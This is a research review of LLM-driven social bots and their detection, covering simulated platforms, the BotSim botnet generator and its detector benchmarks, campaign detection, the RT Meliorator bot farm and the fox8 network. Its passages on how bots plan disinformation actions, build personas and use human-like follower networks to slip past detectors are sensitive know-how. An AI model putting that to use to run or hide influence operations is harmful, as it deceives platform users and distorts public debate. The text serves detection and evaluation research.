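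Fine-tuning also looks more useful than it did in 2025. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 8B three of a user's past replies and asked for a fourth. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples per language, the model's English and German replies were harder to distinguish from human ones than before. This is consistent with the earlier result, where assistant models gained most from fine-tuning, because Qwen3 8B is an assistant model.

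Detection has improved as well. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that the latest general models match specialised detectors without special training. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. The documents averaged 751 words, so this is weak evidence about one-sentence replies. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) found that people had more trouble identifying text from GPT-5 than text from GPT-4, but that GPT-5 was also the better judge.

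Desai and colleagues also found that Claude Fable 5.2, given a single comment by a very active Reddit user, named the right account 69% of the time. A bot that copies one of those accounts may therefore have to pass for that particular person, which is harder than passing for human. All the comments were genuine, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would notice a good imitation.

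### Why simulated users polarise

Researchers who simulate whole platforms usually care more about the group than about individual accounts. For *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a Twitter-like network of 500 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini. They based each persona on a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters. The agents could share news, repost and follow one another. Their feeds mixed posts from accounts they followed with popular posts from strangers.

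The agents split almost completely along party lines. The researchers measured this with the E–I index:

E–I = (follows between parties − follows within parties) / all follows

A value of −1 means complete separation, and 0 means an even mix. The average over five runs was −0.84, so about 8% of follows crossed party lines. Ten percent of posts got 90% of the reposts, and users who were more partisan had slightly more followers.

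Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes to the platform. They showed strangers' posts chronologically, gave popular posts less prominence, promoted posts from the other party, promoted posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning, hid follower and repost counts, and hid biographies. None came close to ending the separation. Promoting empathy and reasoning reduced it most, to −0.74, which means about 13% of follows were between parties. One of the five unmodified runs also reached −0.74, so even this improvement was within the range of ordinary variation.

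Ordering posts by time made attention much more equal but strengthened the link between partisanship and influence. Promoting empathetic posts weakened that link but concentrated attention on the few high-scoring posts.

Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the problem may come from the basic structure of social media, where emotional reposts determine who becomes visible and gains followers. They call their results a starting point and warn that simulations like theirs are hard to validate. Every experiment changed the platform but kept the same personas, so the personas could have caused the separation.

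Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, tested this with the same simulator. The original personas contained blunt statements based on survey answers. They described an agent as loving a group if the respondent had rated it 90 or more out of 100, and as hating it if the rating was 10 or less. They also included the agent's party and 2020 vote. The researchers removed the love and hate statements, then the party, then the vote. They kept the agent's general ideology (such as "slightly liberal") and the issues it considered important.

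With the full persona, almost no follows crossed party lines. Removing the party together with the love and hate statements produced the biggest change and made the network much more mixed. Also removing the vote brought the share of follows between parties close to the 21.5% that an earlier study found among US state legislators on Twitter. The results held across four language models, including GPT-5.4 mini.

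Removing the same statements only from the public biographies had little effect, which helps explain why hiding biographies did so little in the 2025 study. The agents were separating mainly because of how their own prompts described them, rather than what they read about others.

In a questionnaire answered before the agents interacted, those with full personas favoured their own party over the other by 15 points more than the survey respondents they represented. Removing the love and hate statements eliminated this difference. This is better evidence of distortion than the finding that agents with less information about their party are less partisan, which is to be expected.

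Michailidis and colleagues think the cause is salience, meaning how much an opinion matters to someone at a given moment. A survey records what people think about a party, but not how often they think about it. In a prompt, the same answer is present for every decision, even whether to follow someone who posts about cooking. In an extra experiment that supports this explanation, the researchers told half the agents that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it. Political division stayed the same, but as the political statements disappeared, the agents increasingly divided over soccer.

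None of the milder personas matched all the human data. With all three kinds of statement removed, 46% of Democratic agents answered that they would follow a Republican, whereas 33% of liberals followed conservatives in a study of Twitter in 2012. The agents' feelings about the parties had also become milder than those in the survey. And the comparison networks consisted of legislators and people who followed politicians, who aren't typical users. The experiment does show that the original separation is weak evidence about the structure of social media, but it doesn't show how to write a correct persona, or that the six changes to the platform would work with milder personas.

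### Checking a simulation against a field experiment

In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) argue that researchers should measure a simulation's realism in the setting they fitted its parts for. Few studies of platform changes can do this, because human data on the same change rarely exist.

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) tested platform changes meant to get people to engage more with reliable news. They had human data for one of these changes. Their 13,835 agents ran on GPT-4o mini in a version of OASIS, with personas that contained little more than a name, age, gender and level of education. At each of 20 steps, an agent saw 40 real tweets and could like, comment, repost or follow.

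| Change to the feed | News reactions per step | News as a share of all reactions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.23 | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 0.36 | 12.0% |
| Two added, under a celebrity's name | 0.35 | 15.0% |
| Two added, near the top of the feed | 1.62 | 40.8% |

The human data come from a 2024 field experiment by Yu and colleagues, who got YouTube to recommend more news to real users. To compare the simulation with these data, Li and colleagues divided the rise in news's share of activity by the rise in its share of the feed. On YouTube, news's share rose by 11.99 percentage points in the feed and 16.29 points in what people watched, a ratio of 1.36. The simulation's ratios were 1.33 with two extra posts and 1.11 with four.

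The match is less impressive than it looks. An agent that picked posts at random would have a ratio of about 1, because its reactions would contain the same share of news as its feed. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the agent models human interest in news well or only slightly better than random clicking would. It also compares watching videos on YouTube with liking and sharing posts on a simulated Twitter.

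Celebrity names and a place near the top of the feed had the biggest effects on the share of news reactions, but neither effect has been compared with human behaviour. The result for position is especially doubtful. In the unmodified feed, 70% of all reactions went to the first three of the 40 posts. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll down it, whereas the model receives all 40 posts as one long text, and language models often give more weight to the beginning of a long text. To test whether the model responds to a post's rank in the feed or to its place in the prompt, Li and colleagues recommend simulations in which the first does not determine the second, followed by tests with people.

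## BotSim: a simulated Reddit botnet for testing detectors

BotSim simulates malicious bots so that researchers can test detectors on them, whereas most of the simulations described so far try to reproduce how people behave. Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) used it to create 1,000 LLM-driven accounts and mixed the accounts' posts with those of real Reddit users.

To develop a detector, researchers need correctly labelled examples of humans and bots, which are hard to get from a real platform. People who label accounts by hand miss a lot of bots. Qiao and colleagues cite a 2017 test in which people correctly labelled fewer than 24% of the social spambots they were shown, and those bots were older than today's language models. Researchers could release their own bots on a platform and keep a list of them, but that would deceive thousands of users who never agreed to take part. In a simulation,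 the researchers know which accounts are bots because they made them, and no real user reads the false stories.

### From a goal to a comment

BotSim has four parts. The social environment holds the accounts, their posts, a simulated clock and a feed that ranks posts by age and popularity, much as Reddit does. The perception component turns this feed into text for the prompt. The action list lets a bot create a profile, post, comment, repost, like, browse further or stop. The decision centre combines all of this with the bot's persona, its goal, relevant news, and its own earlier posts and comments on the subject, and sends the result to the language model.

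The operator starts with a goal, such as spreading a certain number of false stories about a war within a given period. The model breaks the goal into planned actions, each with an account, a date and a subject. When an action is due, the program builds the prompt, and the model returns details such as the number of the post to answer and the text of the comment. The program adds the comment to the environment, where other bots can see it, and moves on to the next action. If nothing in the feed concerns the planned subject, the bot browses further.

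These bots have less freedom than the agents on Chirper.ai. A plan sets the time, type and subject of each action in advance, and the model only chooses which post to answer and what to write. This is probably realistic for an influence operation, whose operator wants particular messages to appear on particular days. The planning isn't very exact, though. The prompt includes an example plan with eleven actions that should fall between 12 and 14 June, but two are dated 15 and 16 June.

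Qiao and colleagues used BotSim to build the BotSim-24 dataset, which covers six news forums on Reddit, including "worldnews" and "politics", from June 2023 to June 2024. It contains 1,907 real users and 1,000 bots that ran on GPT-4o mini. The bots' task was to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and US politics. The researchers made the bots' profiles, text and interactions resemble those of human users. The bots wrote 49,204 posts and comments, and the humans wrote 82,471.

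The labels for the bots are certain, but those for the humans depend on people's judgement. Five annotators looked at each real account, and the researchers kept it only if more than 80% of them, meaning all five, thought it was human. If people are as bad at telling bots from humans as the researchers say, some of the accounts labelled human may be bots. The rule also removes humans who look a bit odd, the people a detector is most likely to flag by mistake. False positives may therefore look rarer in BotSim-24 than they would be on Reddit.

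### Text-based and network-based detectors

Qiao and colleagues trained 11 detectors on part of BotSim-24 and tested them on the rest. Since 1,907 of the 2,907 accounts are human, a program that calls every account human would be right 65.6% of the time. A detector that uses only the text scored 50.8%. Another, which combines the text with statistics about the account, scored 67.6% but missed most of the bots. The best network-based detector, BotRGCN, scored 89.9%.

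A network-based detector also uses who interacts with whom. It treats every account as a point and every comment as a link from the commenter to the person they answered. It starts with what it knows about each account from the profile and text, then mixes in what it knows about the accounts linked to it. In a much simplified version, each account has one score between 0 (human) and 1 (bot), and the detector updates it like this:

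new score = ½ × own score + ½ × average score of linked accounts

Suppose two accounts write convincingly and each starts with a score of 0.3. The detector updates each score by averaging it with the mean score of the accounts linked to it. The first account is linked to accounts with scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so its new score is 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55. The second is linked to accounts with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so its new score is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector flags only the first. If it repeats the update, each score also reflects accounts two links away.

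Real detectors use a long list of numbers for each account and learn the weights from labelled examples. BotRGCN learns separate weights for different kinds of link, such as commenting on someone's post and replying to someone's comment. This may be one reason for its high score, since GCN, a simpler detector that treats all links alike, scored only 72.7%.

A flaw in BotSim-24 makes this method look better than it is. The human comments are recordings, so bots comment on humans and on each other, but no human ever comments on a bot. Any account that has received a comment from a human must therefore be human, and a detector can do well by using this fact without learning anything about how LLM-driven bots socialise.

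Qiao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and tested its effect by reversing the direction of randomly chosen links. The accuracy of two network-based detectors fell at first, then recovered once they had reversed more than half of the links. When half are reversed, links between humans and bots run equally often in both directions, so direction doesn't help detectors tell humans from bots. When all are reversed, humans comment on bots but bots never comment on humans, which is as easy to detect as the original pattern.

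The flaw exaggerates a real tendency for people to ignore bots. In samples from three older datasets of Twitter accounts, links from humans to bots made up only 0%, 2.4% and 14.7% of the total. Qiao and colleagues expect people to interact more with bots that write well, which would make network-based detection harder.

### Are these bots harder to detect?

Qiao and colleagues conclude that detectors that work on traditional bots perform worse on BotSim-24, but their results support this only for some detectors. The table compares BotSim-24 with TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22, two collections of Twitter accounts.

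| Accuracy | TwiBot-20 | TwiBot-22 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 71.3% | 70.2% | 50.8% |
| Text and account statistics | 85.1% | 72.6% | 67.6% |
| Account statistics only (random forest) | 85.0% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Network-based (BotRGCN) | 86.8% | 79.6% | 89.9% |
| Most common label for every account | 55.7% | 86.0% | 65.6% |

The two detectors that use text did clearly worse on BotSim-24, but BotRGCN did better on it than on either Twitter dataset. A fairer comparison is the share of the errors in the last row that each detector avoids. The random forest avoids 66% of them on TwiBot-20 but only 29% on BotSim-24, while BotRGCN avoids about 70% on both.

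In the TwiBot-22 column, the best detector did worse than a program that calls everyone human. Qiao and colleagues blame the dataset's labels, most of which came from an automatic procedure instead of people. The 86% for calling everyone human may also be the wrong figure to compare with. *MAG-Bot* (Zhao and Qi, 2026) sampled 2,000 humans and 2,000 bots from TwiBot-22 and kept its original division into training and test data, which put 164 of the humans and 421 of the bots in the test set. At the scale of the full dataset, the test set would have about 70,500 humans and 29,500 bots, so calling everyone human would score about 71%. Qiao and colleagues describe a random division, which would make 86% correct. Either way, their best detector did better on BotSim-24 than on TwiBot-22.

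The other detectors may have done worse for reasons other than better bots. BotSim-24 comes from Reddit, while the older datasets come from Twitter. BotSim also couldn't generate an account's age or karma realistically, so the researchers left these out, and the detectors had only ten statistics per account.

### A more human network

If BotRGCN relies on unrealistic links, bots with more realistic links should be harder to detect. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Individual Mimicry* with a system called GraphMind. They trained small Qwen3 models on follows and interactions among real Twitter users, then used the models to build a follower network for 1,000 simulated bots. For the tests, they added 1,000 human accounts from TwiBot-20.

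The bots' network shares some overall features with a human one. Two bots are 4.77 steps apart on average, compared with 4.7 for two people on Facebook. In three earlier simulations, including BotSim, fewer than 2% of pairs had any path between them.

BotRGCN's scores of 72.4% on the GraphMind accounts and 89.9% on BotSim-24 aren't directly comparable. Bu and colleagues say they trained their detectors on TwiBot-22 and tested them on each simulated dataset. But their BotSim-24 scores are identical to those of Qiao and colleagues, who trained the detectors on BotSim-24 itself. Detectors usually do worse on data unlike their training data, however human the bots are. There may also be a copying error, because seven of the eight scores for detectors that use only account statistics are the same for GraphMind and EvoBot, a different simulation.

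The better evidence comes from switching off parts of GraphMind. BotRGCN scored 87.5% when both of GraphMind's trained components were off, 79.8% with only the component that chooses whom to follow, and 72.4% with the component that varies how bots treat their contacts as well. Two other network-based detectors lost a similar amount. A human-like network therefore seems to make bots harder to find, though 72.4% is still well above the 50% expected from guessing. It is also unclear how much of this an operator could achieve on a real platform, because operators can make their bots follow one another but can't make real people follow them back.

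### What the profile gives away

A detector can also work without the network. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines profile text with behaviour. One part processes the profile text with GPT-2. The other takes numerical data, such as follower counts and the scores of two tools that estimate whether AI wrote each post. TRACE-Bot also measures how repetitive an account's activity is. It writes the account's history as a string of letters (O for an original post, R for a repost, P for a reply) and compresses it. A repetitive string such as OOOOOOOO shrinks more than a varied one such as OPROOPRP.

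The researchers tested TRACE-Bot on BotSim-24 and on Fox8-23, which contains 1,140 human accounts and 1,140 real Twitter bots exposed by error messages they posted. The last column is derived from the other figures and doesn't appear in the paper.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Humans wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox8-23 | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 4 of 228 |
| BotSim-24 | 97.5% | 95.7% | 99.5% | 9 of 200 |

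Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, and recall is the share of bots the detector flags. The number of false positives on BotSim-24 is uncertain because the paper lists 1,000 humans and 1,906 bots, roughly the reverse of the actual counts. If the labels were also swapped in the tests, TRACE-Bot missed nine bots and wrongly flagged one human.

Even a low false-positive rate matters when bots are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 accounts are bots and TRACE-Bot performs as it did on Fox8-23. It would flag 987 bots and about 1,740 humans, so almost two-thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to real people.

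TRACE-Bot would probably do worse than that on a real platform, because its results depend heavily on profile data. On BotSim-24, profile data alone gave 99.0% accuracy, higher than the full system, while everything except the profile gave only 78.3%. The same model wrote the names and descriptions of all 1,000 bots, so TRACE-Bot may have learned to recognise that particular batch. Profile data alone also matched the full system on Fox8-23. The human accounts in that dataset were collected several years before the bots, and profile data includes the account's creation date, so a detector could score well just by flagging newer accounts.

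The tests show that the bots' text can often be distinguished from human writing, which Qiao and colleagues had called nearly impossible. With only the scores from the two AI-text tools, TRACE-Bot was right 79.5% of the time on a test set that appears to have been half bots.

Small changes in test setup also seem to affect scores a great deal. Wang and colleagues ran three versions of BotRGCN on BotSim-24, and the best scored 69.2%, about 20 points below the score in the original paper. CACL, another network-based detector, scored 97.0%. If the test set had 400 accounts, as the figures imply, CACL classified only two fewer accounts correctly than TRACE-Bot.

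### Several models audit an account

MAG-Bot uses language models to detect bots. One model examines an account's activity, a second examines its language, and a third checks whether its biography and interests fit together. A fourth decides from their reports alone whether the account is a bot. This lets a moderator see why the system flagged it.

Zhao and Qi tested this on the 585 accounts from TwiBot-22 described above. The accounts were real, but the dataset dates from 2022, so few if any of the bots would have used a modern language model.

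| | Accuracy | Bots flagged | Humans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language model | 58.5% | 60% | about 45% |
| MAG-Bot | 70.2% | 83% | about 60% |
| XGBoost (trained on account features) | 73.3% | 96% | about 86% |
| Call every account a bot | 72.0% | 100% | 100% |

The human column is again calculated from the published precision and recall. Accuracy is a poor measure here because 72% of the accounts in the test set are bots, so XGBoost gets the highest accuracy by flagging nearly everyone. If we average the share of bots caught and the share of humans cleared, MAG-Bot scores about 61%, the single model 57% and XGBoost 55%, where guessing would score 50%. Using several models helped, but a system that flags 60% of humans is no use for removing accounts automatically.

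Zhao and Qi report that the extra false positives were mostly institutional accounts run by people, and individuals who post about only one part of their lives. Wrong labels may explain some of these apparent mistakes, and some of the apparent successes. The paper's main example of a success is an account that appears to belong to an academic in Tel Aviv. Its nine collected tweets include a thank-you and news of a paper. The single model classified it as human and MAG-Bot as a bot, which matches the label, but this evidence doesn't clearly show that the label is right.

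### Looking for campaigns

A single account may be impossible to classify, but an influence operation needs many accounts to push the same message. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (2022) found similar patterns of coordination in fake grassroots campaigns from many countries. It argues that people hired for such campaigns have little reason to spend time on distinctive personas or vary their behaviour between accounts. A language model can produce that variety with little effort, so this particular weakness may disappear, although the accounts must still repeat the campaign's message.

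*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) builds on this by rating individual messages and then looking for clusters of probable AI text by user, time and topic. This can make a weak detector useful. Suppose a detector flags 60% of AI-written messages and 5% of human ones. One flagged message proves little, but among 20 messages we would expect 12 flags if AI wrote them all and one if people did. This only works if the detector's errors are independent. For example, someone who uses a chatbot to correct their English might be wrongly flagged every time.

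Grimme planted GPT-written messages in real streams of posts, and the method found clear patterns in these artificial campaigns. In posts about the 2024 US presidential election, it found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. This second finding is harder to check because nobody has a list of which messages AI wrote.

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) also planted campaigns in real data, and they report errors in more detail. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels about the wars in Gaza and Iran, then added groups of 5 to 20 channels that pushed invented stories among ordinary posts. Detectors that look for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting each found only campaigns with the trait it looked for. A detector that compares the meaning of posts, even between English and Russian, ranked campaign channels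 above real ones almost perfectly when each campaign channel pushed the story four times a day.

The detector did much worse with one such post a day. On average, at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. To catch 80% of the campaign channels in the hardest test, it also had to flag 16.6% of the real channels. These false positives included 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. This kind of detector treats channels that repeat the same sources as coordinated, so a platform that used it to find quiet campaigns would penalise some political communities far more than others.

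### Do results on simulated bots transfer to real ones?

Antonakaki and Ioannidis provide the most direct test, because they planted campaigns in both real Telegram data and a simulation of the same channels. For a campaign that posted frequently, the detector that compares meanings had an AUROC of 1.00 in the real data but about 0.6 (0.5 is guessing) with the same texts in the simulation.

All the ordinary channels in the simulation ran on one language model and reacted to the same news, so they looked about 40 times more coordinated than the real channels did. This was the main reason the campaign couldn't stand out. The campaign's channels also published more ordinary posts in the simulation than in the real data, which would have hidden it further, but the researchers consider this a smaller effect.

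BotSim-24 avoids this problem because its background users are real people. Only the bots are simulated, and they are probably too easy to detect. They all came from one program and one base model, and no human replied to them. A detector trained on them can learn quirks of this setup that a different botnet may not share, so high scores on BotSim-24 are weak evidence that it would work on Reddit. Low scores are more informative, since a detector that fails even with these advantages is unlikely to do better without them.

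Simulated bots may still be useful as training material. *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (2025) added posts from simulated bots to a detector's training data, and the detector became better at finding bots in communities it hadn't trained on. But those communities belonged to the same original dataset, so the result doesn't show that the detector would recognise new LLM-driven bots on another platform.

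Researchers can also collect real bots without releasing any. In *TBTrackerX*, Akhtar, Masood and colleagues (2026) set up a bait account on X that posted short messages containing words known to attract scammers, such as the name of a cryptocurrency wallet. In March 2024 it received 4,452 replies from 2,647 accounts that the researchers identified as bots. A classifier then separated the malicious bots from those offering legitimate services, with an F1 score of 0.88. The operations used fake followers to make the bots look legitimate, though not every account necessarily used a language model. The method finds only bots that respond to the bait, so it would miss an account that spends months discussing politics before it starts to push a message.

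## Meliorator: the RT bot farm on X

Employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, built Meliorator to create fake personas on X and post through them. Unlike the bots in BotSim's simulated disinformation campaign, Meliorator's accounts operated on a real platform. On 9 July 2024, the US government announced that it had seized two internet domains behind the operation and searched 968 accounts. The same day, US, Dutch and Canadian agencies described the software in a joint advisory, *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (FBI, 2024).

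US officials described Meliorator as a bot farm enhanced by generative AI. The published evidence shows fairly clearly how operators created and controlled the accounts, but there is very little on whether the software used a language model or what the model did.

### Who built it and who paid

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners*, the software began as a project at RT, whose leadership wanted ways to distribute material beyond television. A deputy editor-in-chief, whom the department calls Individual A, organised the development. Individual B and others carried it out and began buying infrastructure in April 2022. RT's leadership approved the project, according to CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm*.

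In early 2023, after work on Meliorator had begun, an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up what the U.S. Department of Justice calls a private intelligence organisation, with the Kremlin's approval and funding. Individual A and other RT employees joined it, and its members had access to the bot farm. The department doesn't say who paid for the first year of development, though RT is the obvious candidate.

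These are allegations from FBI affidavits, which rely partly on a tip from an unnamed US agency. The Dutch intelligence services, AIVD and MIVD, made their own assessment and considered it very likely that the Russian government was involved in developing the software. The Dutch ministers of the interior and defence reported this to parliament in a letter, *Verstoringsactie van een Russische offensieve cybercampagne* (2024). RT's press office responded to the allegations with a joke: "Farming is a beloved pastime for millions of Russians."

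### Where the accounts were aimed

The advisory says RT affiliates spread disinformation "to and about" the United States, Poland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Ukraine and Israel. CyberScoop reports that the operation targeted audiences in these countries. The Dutch ministers' letter, however, describes an operation aimed at public debate in the United States. The operation used a server in the Netherlands, but the Dutch services had no indication that anyone had used the server to influence debate there or elsewhere in Europe.

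The words "and about" probably explain the difference. For example, a fake account with an American persona, "Ricardo Abbott" of Minneapolis, posted propaganda about Poland. In its November 2023 video, Vladimir Putin described parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as gifts from the Russian forces that had fought the Nazis. The agencies mention personas of several nationalities, so some accounts may have addressed other audiences, but all four examples published by the U.S. Department of Justice come from supposed Americans.

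RT had access to Meliorator from 2022, and the published examples date from October and November 2023. As of June 2024, the software worked only on X, but its code contained references to Facebook and Instagram, which the agencies interpret as a plan to expand.

### How the FBI counted 968 accounts

The operators registered their accounts with email addresses at two domains they controlled. The FBI connected 968 accounts to the operation, but it could have missed any that were registered another way.

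The government seized the domains but not the accounts, which it obtained a warrant to search. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, X had already suspended a significant number of the accounts before the government acted. X then voluntarily suspended the rest.

Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They’ve Unraveled A Russian Bot Network* explains how the FBI checked the original tip. X supplied the email addresses behind suspect accounts, and the FBI looked up who had bought the email domains. It then followed a chain of linked email accounts to a phone number belonging to one of the two RT employees.

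The FBI did this without needing to judge whether a post sounded human, and better writing would not have hidden the shared domains. The detectors tested on BotSim-24 had only public information such as profiles, posts and links between accounts, whereas a platform can also see how people register.

### "Souls" and "thoughts"

Operators controlled the accounts through a panel called Brigadir, which had one tab for "souls" and another for "thoughts". A program called Taras was the back end.

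A soul was an identity stored in a database. To create one, the operator chose an archetype or set particular details, and the software filled in the rest. The archetype determined the persona's location, politics and biographical details, and grouped accounts with similar views. An account kept its archetype for as long as it existed.

A thought was a prepared scenario that the software could carry out for one soul or a whole group. Scenarios included liking, sharing or reposting other people's posts, commenting on them with a video or a link, and routine tasks such as logging in. The software also hid the operators' location.

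This arrangement makes it easy for a few people to run many accounts. To spread a new video, for example, an operator could choose twenty souls with suitable politics and apply one scenario to all of them, instead of posting from each account by hand. The advisory doesn't include a complete scenario, so it is unclear how much an operator had to specify each time, or how much the twenty comments would have differed.

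### Three kinds of account

The agencies describe three kinds of account, each with its own job:

| Profile | Job |
|---|---|
| Full profile with photos, a name, a location and a short bio that indicates the persona's politics | Spread the operation's material and do most of the visible activity |
| Little more than a username, with very few original posts | Like posts that other accounts had already shared |
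| Persona built from data that a web crawler had collected, or from other data collections | Gain followers, then repeat and amplify disinformation from bots and other accounts |

The agencies considered personas built from collected data to be the most convincing because these accounts were very active and attracted followers. They name one source of the data, a website called Nemezida, but don't say whose information it was or how much of it appeared in the profiles.

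Dividing the work this way saves effort. An account that argues about Ukraine needs a plausible identity, since people may look at its profile before deciding whether to believe it. An account that only likes posts writes nothing, so it needs almost no persona. If a platform ranks posts by popularity, as the simulators described earlier do, these likes could also help a post reach more people.

Different kinds of accounts also call for different detectors. A text-based detector has almost nothing to analyze in an account that only likes posts, but a network-based one could detect that hundreds of nearly empty accounts like the same few users' posts. The agencies don't say how many accounts of each kind there were, but if most only liked posts, most of the bot farm didn't need a language model.

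### Which parts came from AI

Much of what made the accounts look like people came from ordinary software:

| Part of the account | Where it came from | AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Profile photos on the full profiles | AI image tools, according to the agencies, which also credit a program called Faker | Yes, though the image tool is unclear |
| Biographical details on the full profiles | The operator's choices and Faker | No |
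| Location and politics | The archetype, through a purpose-built algorithm | Unclear |
| Personas built from collected data | A web crawler and other data collections | No, according to the agencies |
| Likes and reposts | Prepared scenarios | No sign of it |
| Written messages | The software chose topic and framing to suit the archetype | Possibly |

Faker is a free tool that programmers normally use to fill test databases with made-up names and addresses. It generates them from lists and patterns, so it can give a persona a name, a job and a home town without AI. The advisory attributes the profile photos to AI and then, in the next sentence, to Faker. Faker doesn't normally create realistic faces, so the developers probably combined it with an image generator or a collection of AI-made pictures.

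It is harder to tell whether a language model wrote the messages. A language model could choose a topic and framing to suit an archetype, but so could a program with a separate pool of messages for each political type. Neither the advisory nor the U.S. Department of Justice names a language model or identifies a particular post as AI-written. The department says bot farms can include AI components "such as image production or text generation", but doesn't specify which of these Meliorator had.

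The four example posts don't settle the matter, because all of them shared videos, which takes very little writing. Three showed Putin speaking, and the fourth made a claim about the number of foreign fighters in Ukraine.

The dates are weak evidence that a language model wasn't central to Meliorator. The developers began buying infrastructure about seven months before ChatGPT came out, so they probably didn't design the system around a chatbot. But programmers could already pay to use language models in 2022, and the team could have added one later. FBI Director Christopher Wray also spoke of "AI-generated foreign disinformation", so the FBI may have had evidence it didn't publish.

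Some commentary goes well beyond what the agencies showed. In CSIS's *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?*, Emily Harding argues that AI can now write a divisive message, adapt it for different audiences and distribute it quickly. Language models can do this, but the published evidence doesn't show that Meliorator did. Harding also writes that Russia proved AI can trick platforms into believing bots are people, but X's earlier suspensions suggest that this often failed.

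### How it compares with an LLM-driven bot

Of the four inputs of a fully equipped LLM-driven bot, Meliorator clearly had a persona, in the form of a soul. It also had a menu of actions, but the operator, not a model, seems to have chosen from it.

There is less evidence of the other two inputs. At least one account replied to posts by a candidate for federal office, so either a person or the software must have found those posts. The advisory doesn't describe the software giving a language model a feed and letting it choose what to answer, or a memory that added an account's old posts to a prompt. The database kept the persona consistent, but nothing published shows that it kept the account's opinions consistent across posts.

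On this evidence, Meliorator reached at most the middle degree of automation, in which a script controls the actions and a model may write the text. BotSim's model did more, since it made the plan and chose which posts to answer. In some later influence operations, a model also decided whether to like, share or comment.

Meliorator's handling of direct messages supports this reading. The software could receive and answer them but generally avoided doing so, which the FBI and its partners attribute to the need to respond in real time. An operator can prepare a public comment with a video days ahead and use it under many posts, but a stock reply to a private message would quickly look odd if it didn't fit what the other person had just written. A language model given the conversation in its prompt could reply within seconds, so the avoidance suggests either that Meliorator had no such model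 or that its operators didn't trust it to hold a conversation.

The agencies wrote the advisory to help platforms find the accounts, and they printed only short extracts of the code. The unpublished code could have included a model that read the feed, which limits the comparison.

### How many people saw the posts?

There is very little public evidence of how many people the bot farm reached. According to Talking Points Memo, the FBI's affidavit cites only two posts. The account that shared Putin's remarks about "gifts" had 23 followers, and the affidavit gives no figures for the reply to the candidate or for the hundreds of other accounts. WAMC's *U.S. says Russian bot farm used AI to impersonate Americans* (2024) reports that it was unclear how many people followed the accounts or interacted with their posts, and that X didn't respond to a request for comment.

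The account with 23 followers was one of 968, and the FBI did not choose it to be typical, so its small following does not show that the operation was feeble. Follower counts also miss much of the possible audience for a reply, because a comment under a candidate's post can reach the candidate's readers even if the commenter has no followers. Estimating the audience would require view counts for each post, and measuring influence would require knowing whether anyone changed their mind.

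The domain seizures don't show how many people the operation reached either. CyberScoop reports that an FBI official expected them to have a significant impact because the operators could no longer use those domains to create new accounts or to receive the emails X sent to existing ones. That is a good reason to think the seizures disrupted the bot farm, but the same reasoning would hold if hardly anyone had read its posts.

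## Two networks of automated replies on X

The published evidence does not show whether a language model wrote any of Meliorator's posts. The evidence is much stronger for two other networks, whose accounts sometimes posted messages in which the model refused a request or mentioned its instructions. Researchers found the first, fox8, on Twitter in spring 2023, shortly before the site became X. The second replied to posts about the 2024 US elections.

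### Fox8

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. They found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 accounts checked by hand, 76 seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Some of the others repeatedly linked to the same three websites, including fox8.news. The researchers found 1,140 accounts that linked to at least one of the three.

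The websites looked like news outlets, but all their articles were taken from publishers such as Forbes, and visitors were prompted to install suspicious software. About 3% of the bots' tweets linked to these websites. Most of the bots' other activity promoted cryptocurrencies.

Most of the accounts were over seven years old, but the websites dated only from February 2023, so the operator may have bought or taken over existing accounts. Many posted selfies copied from Instagram and other sites. On average, 26% of an account's tweets were original, 36% were replies and 38% were retweets or quotes. This mix varied much more among human accounts. Yang and Menczer suspect one program chose every bot's actions at random with fixed probabilities. The bots also followed and replied to one another. The chance that one fox8 account had replied to another was 0.2%, about 12 times the rate among the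 other accounts that had posted the phrase.

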